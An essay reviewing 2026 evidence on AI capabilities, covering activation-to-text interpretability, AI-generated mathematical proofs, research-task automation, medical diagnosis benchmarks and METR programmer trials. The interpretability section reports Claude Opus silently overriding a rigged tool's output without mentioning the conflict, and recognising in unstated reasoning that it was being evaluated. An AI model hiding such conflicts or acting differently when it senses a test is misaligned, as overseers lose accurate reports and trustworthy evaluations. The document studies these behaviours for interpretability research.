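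People also give plausible but mistaken accounts of their own thinking, so a model's description of how it adds, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether it can add. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that nobody can directly observe the process that an explanation is supposed to describe. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, which can give conflicting results.

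### Translating activations into text

Circuit tracing takes a lot of work, and its graphs are hard to read. A newer approach is to train another model to describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as the share of variance explained:

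$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Initial training on Claude's summaries of the text gave the pair a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

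The descriptions helped explain a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's output. The model had to use a program to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the program to return 492, but Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. Circuit tracing supported this explanation, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem.

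Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted other words to match, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then wrote a line about a mouse or a house. A stricter test used a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated that even ones would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not name the desired output, so it cannot have worked just by making a particular word more likely.

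The descriptions indicated that Opus recognised it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. This evaluation awareness is the most relevant finding for anyone interpreting benchmark scores. On seven of those ten evaluations, Opus never wrote that it was being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions included the benchmark's name.

### How faithful the translations are

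The same descriptions contain many false statements. In one case the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

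Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction is the wrong test because a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point in 1966 about the phrase "the man drinking a martini", which can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) supports the objection with experiments, finding that a claim's importance for reconstruction can differ from the model's own sensitivity to it.

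Another problem is that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses evidence that descriptions may draw on the verbaliser's processing instead of the studied model's. This weakens the SWE-bench example. An activation might encode only that the task involves a Django bug, and the verbaliser, which began as a copy of Opus, could supply the benchmark's name from its own knowledge.

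A verbaliser might also only reword the text that the model is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a good design for testing this. It studies copies of a model that have each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. Every copy receives the same user message, so a verbaliser that only reworded the message could not identify which word each copy was hiding.

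The most discouraging results come from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the summer of 2026. When the researchers started with a verbaliser that gave implausible descriptions, training for reconstruction raised the share of plausible ones only from 0.08% to 0.7%. With a better verbaliser, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. This suggests that the descriptions make sense largely because of the summaries used at the start, and that training for reconstruction does little to make them true. The researchers leave open whether their results apply at larger scale, and they point out that an implausible description is not necessarily false. Anthropic's descriptions did become more informative with training, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

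Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) propose a partial remedy in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their system reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions from that reconstruction alone. Anyone can compare the reconstruction with the original text and see where an error came in. This makes it easier to check what information an activation contains, but not how the original model uses it.

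### From full accounts to practical tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months (*Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The shift is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text reveals less about its methods. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues described as a move away from "ambitious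 reverse-engineering" (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

Other researchers think the field is giving up too soon on single neurons, which many had considered hopeless to study because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people misread the early evidence, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

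Researchers can understand single neurons without understanding how they work together, as the arithmetic study shows. Nikankin and colleagues found a rule for 91% of the important neurons, then tried to explain why Llama 3 8B gets some problems wrong. They expected those problems to have too few relevant neurons, but on average the failed problems had more than the ones the model solved. In total, though, the neurons supported the right answer slightly less on the failed problems.

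## Evidence from open problems and practical work

Mathematicians and computers can check a model's 200-page proof, even though nobody can yet trace the model's activations through it. If the proof is valid and nobody had proved the theorem before, the model cannot have copied the proof from its training data. Practical work is less clear-cut evidence, but it shows how often models succeed at jobs that people needed done anyway.

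### Why an unsolved problem is a strong test

An open problem has no known solution that could have leaked into the training data, as benchmark answers often do. A proof is also very hard to guess, because every step has to hold. If a reliable checker rejects every invalid proof, even thousands of attempts don't weaken the evidence.

Problems that somebody has solved but not published have the same advantage. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, ten problems from their own research whose solutions had never been online, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI's chief scientist said that an internal model had probably solved at least five, one fewer than the company first announced, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The answers were difficult to mark. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness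 in such specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review. But all ten problems were known to be solvable, so a failure counted against the model, whereas a model may fail to prove an open conjecture because the conjecture is false.

### Ten Erdős problems that were not open

People can easily mistake a solved problem for an unsolved one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that the company's model had solved ten of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions. In the archive, "open" meant that Bloom did not know of a solution. The executive deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*.

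Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it shows skill at searching the literature rather than at proving theorems. Storyboard18 reports that by January 2026 mathematicians had confirmed some autonomous progress by AI systems on the archive's problems, along with cases where a model had helped by finding earlier research.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question he posed in 1946. This time Bloom put his name to a paper verifying the result.

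### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Another proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Most of the results are general arguments, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases.

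When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many other problems it had spent money on without a solution. In October the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. These rates are low, but mathematicians had failed to solve any of the problems.

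OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 others. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the release, which is low for new mathematics. That figure excludes the model's failed attempts on the other 3,600 or so problems, which remain unpublished, so it isn't the model's own error rate.

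About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A reader then only has to trust that the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how the two can differ. A short piece of code seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the statement as valid code, but no proof of it would pass the check, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false.

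For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, and anyone who wants to use a result can look up which part the computer checked.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Seven weeks later, AI models settled one of the central questions of theoretical computer science. It concerns two quantities that look almost alike. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix A, both add up products that take one entry from each row and column:

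$$\det A=\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)},\qquad \operatorname{perm} A=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

Here σ runs through all the ways to match rows with columns, and sgn(σ) is +1 or −1. For a 20-by-20 matrix, the sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can make the entries below the diagonal zero and multiply those on it, which takes a few thousand operations for this matrix. This shortcut does not work for the permanent, and the best known methods need roughly 2ⁿ operations for an n-by-n matrix.

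In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps polynomial in n. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It has now been proved. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof written by an internal version of its model Claude, and OpenAI released another proof about four hours later. Both companies supplied Lean versions.

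The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson compares the two results in a blog post. By Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's theorem requires at least this many operations, for some positive constant c:

$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}}=n^{\,c(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

A polynomial such as n⁵ has a fixed exponent, but the exponent here grows with n, slowly but without limit, so the expression eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. Both bounds are far below 2ⁿ, so the exact complexity of computing the permanent is still unknown. The proofs exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in those systems, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

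*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) cites Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thinks the advance on VP≠VNP goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had. Three days earlier, news broke that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic models. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to an earlier post by Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

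### What the proofs leave open

These results rule out the simplest sceptical view, that language models succeed only by retrieving stored answers. No web page contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to retrieve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* had already called the AI results of early 2026 an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, and there are now hundreds of such cases.

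The proofs do, however, clearly draw on stored methods. Aaronson describes both VP ≠ VNP proofs as a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in OpenAI's August proofs. Human mathematicians also combine known methods, so this does not make the theorems less impressive, but it does mean that web data supplied many of the methods and arguments.

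How much the later training added is unknown, because neither company has published a comparison of its base and finished models on these problems.

The amount of search also varied widely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time. If each agent had worked alone with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been over 99%. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what a single agent can do.

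The October results are much better evidence on this point. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how many false starts the model made on the rest.

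Publicly available models have also produced new theorems. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for a classic problem, finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. They then carefully verified and simplified the argument, so the success depended on both the model and experts who could tell that the argument was right.

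### Research tasks at OpenAI

Few jobs have anything like a proof checker. OpenAI has been measuring how often AI agents complete the work its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

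The researchers chose the tasks in the course of their work, so the tasks are realistic and most are unlikely to have had answers on the web. But people learn what agents are good at and give them more of it. If monitoring and inference code were the only two kinds of task, an average of 46% would mean that about 39% of the tasks were monitoring. If that share rose to 60%, the average would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

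The study had no comparison group of people doing the same tasks, and OpenAI assessed the results itself. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier edition, from September, left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

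In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still fail at most of the inference code it is asked to write, but a manager who heard only the word "intern" would probably expect more consistent results.

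AI appears to handle longer tasks on benchmarks than in real research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in real research.

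The models and tasks differ, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction makes sense. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and a program can mark them, while a real research task often depends on knowing the code, the earlier experiments and what a colleague wants. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR has found measurement getting harder as models improve.

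### Diagnosing simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared physicians with MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. In each written test case, the solver starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. In the original 2025 version of the test, one language model revealed findings only on request, and made up plausible ones when the case record lacked them. A second model marked the diagnosis against the published answer, using a scoring guide written by physicians.

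On the hardest cases, 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO got 83% right. Generalist physicians got 22% right from memory and 36% with textbooks and web searches, as 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the physicians 47%.

Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so the comparison is sensitive to its conditions. An earlier version of the study found an even wider gap, 85.5% against an average of 20% for 21 physicians, according to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO* (2026). In the new study the physicians still worked alone, and all were generalists. The study supports the claim that the system beats a lone generalist at this exercise by a wide margin, but it did not test specialists or teams, who would normally handle cases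 this hard in a hospital.

The journal prints its cases with their diagnoses, so a model could have seen the answers in training, which can't happen with an open problem. The 2025 researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases as a check, but newer models may have trained on those too. The emergency cases help a little because they came from hospital admissions and are less likely to be on the web with a diagnosis attached. The system did almost as well on them, but they may also have been easier, since the physicians scored 11 points higher on them.

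Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the panel added a further gain. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Cases in a medical journal also always have a diagnosis worth publishing, so a test built from them can't show how often the system would look for a rare disease in someone with a cold. The simulation also didn't establish any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital.

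### Programmers with and without AI

METR's trials of programmers have the strongest design of these studies because METR randomized when people could use AI. In early 2025, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they already planned to do, typically taking about two hours each. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task, so they could compare tasks done with and without AI by the same people from the same lists. The developers reported their own times, and METR had screen recordings.

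Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had just done the work and were still wrong about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust users' survey estimates of how much time a model saves them.

The developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so we can compare a benchmark score with field results for the same model. METR also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from the trial's projects on its own and then checked by hand whether the projects could have accepted its code.

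| Evidence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, as Anthropic reported at launch | 62.3% solved |
| 18 tasks from the trial's projects, marked by tests | 38% passed |
| The same 18 tasks, marked by hand | none ready to use |
| Developers using it or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% slower |

The first two rows differ partly because they cover different tasks, and the 38% is very rough because it comes from only 18 tasks. The second and third rows concern the same code. Even when that code worked, it lacked things a maintainer would insist on, such as documentation or adequate tests of its own. In 2026 METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human-written fixes. Faults in SWE-bench also make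 some correct fixes fail, but counting fixes that maintainers would reject has the opposite effect and makes a score look more useful than it is.

None of this evidence covers the models of late 2026. METR began a larger follow-up trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported on it in February 2026. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both intervals included no effect. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which hampered the trial. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided.

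The estimate is biased downwards when developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose that AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 25%, but a developer who withholds every task that AI speeds up will show no saving. METR concluded that the real speed-up was probably larger than its figures, and that it would have to change the design of the experiment.
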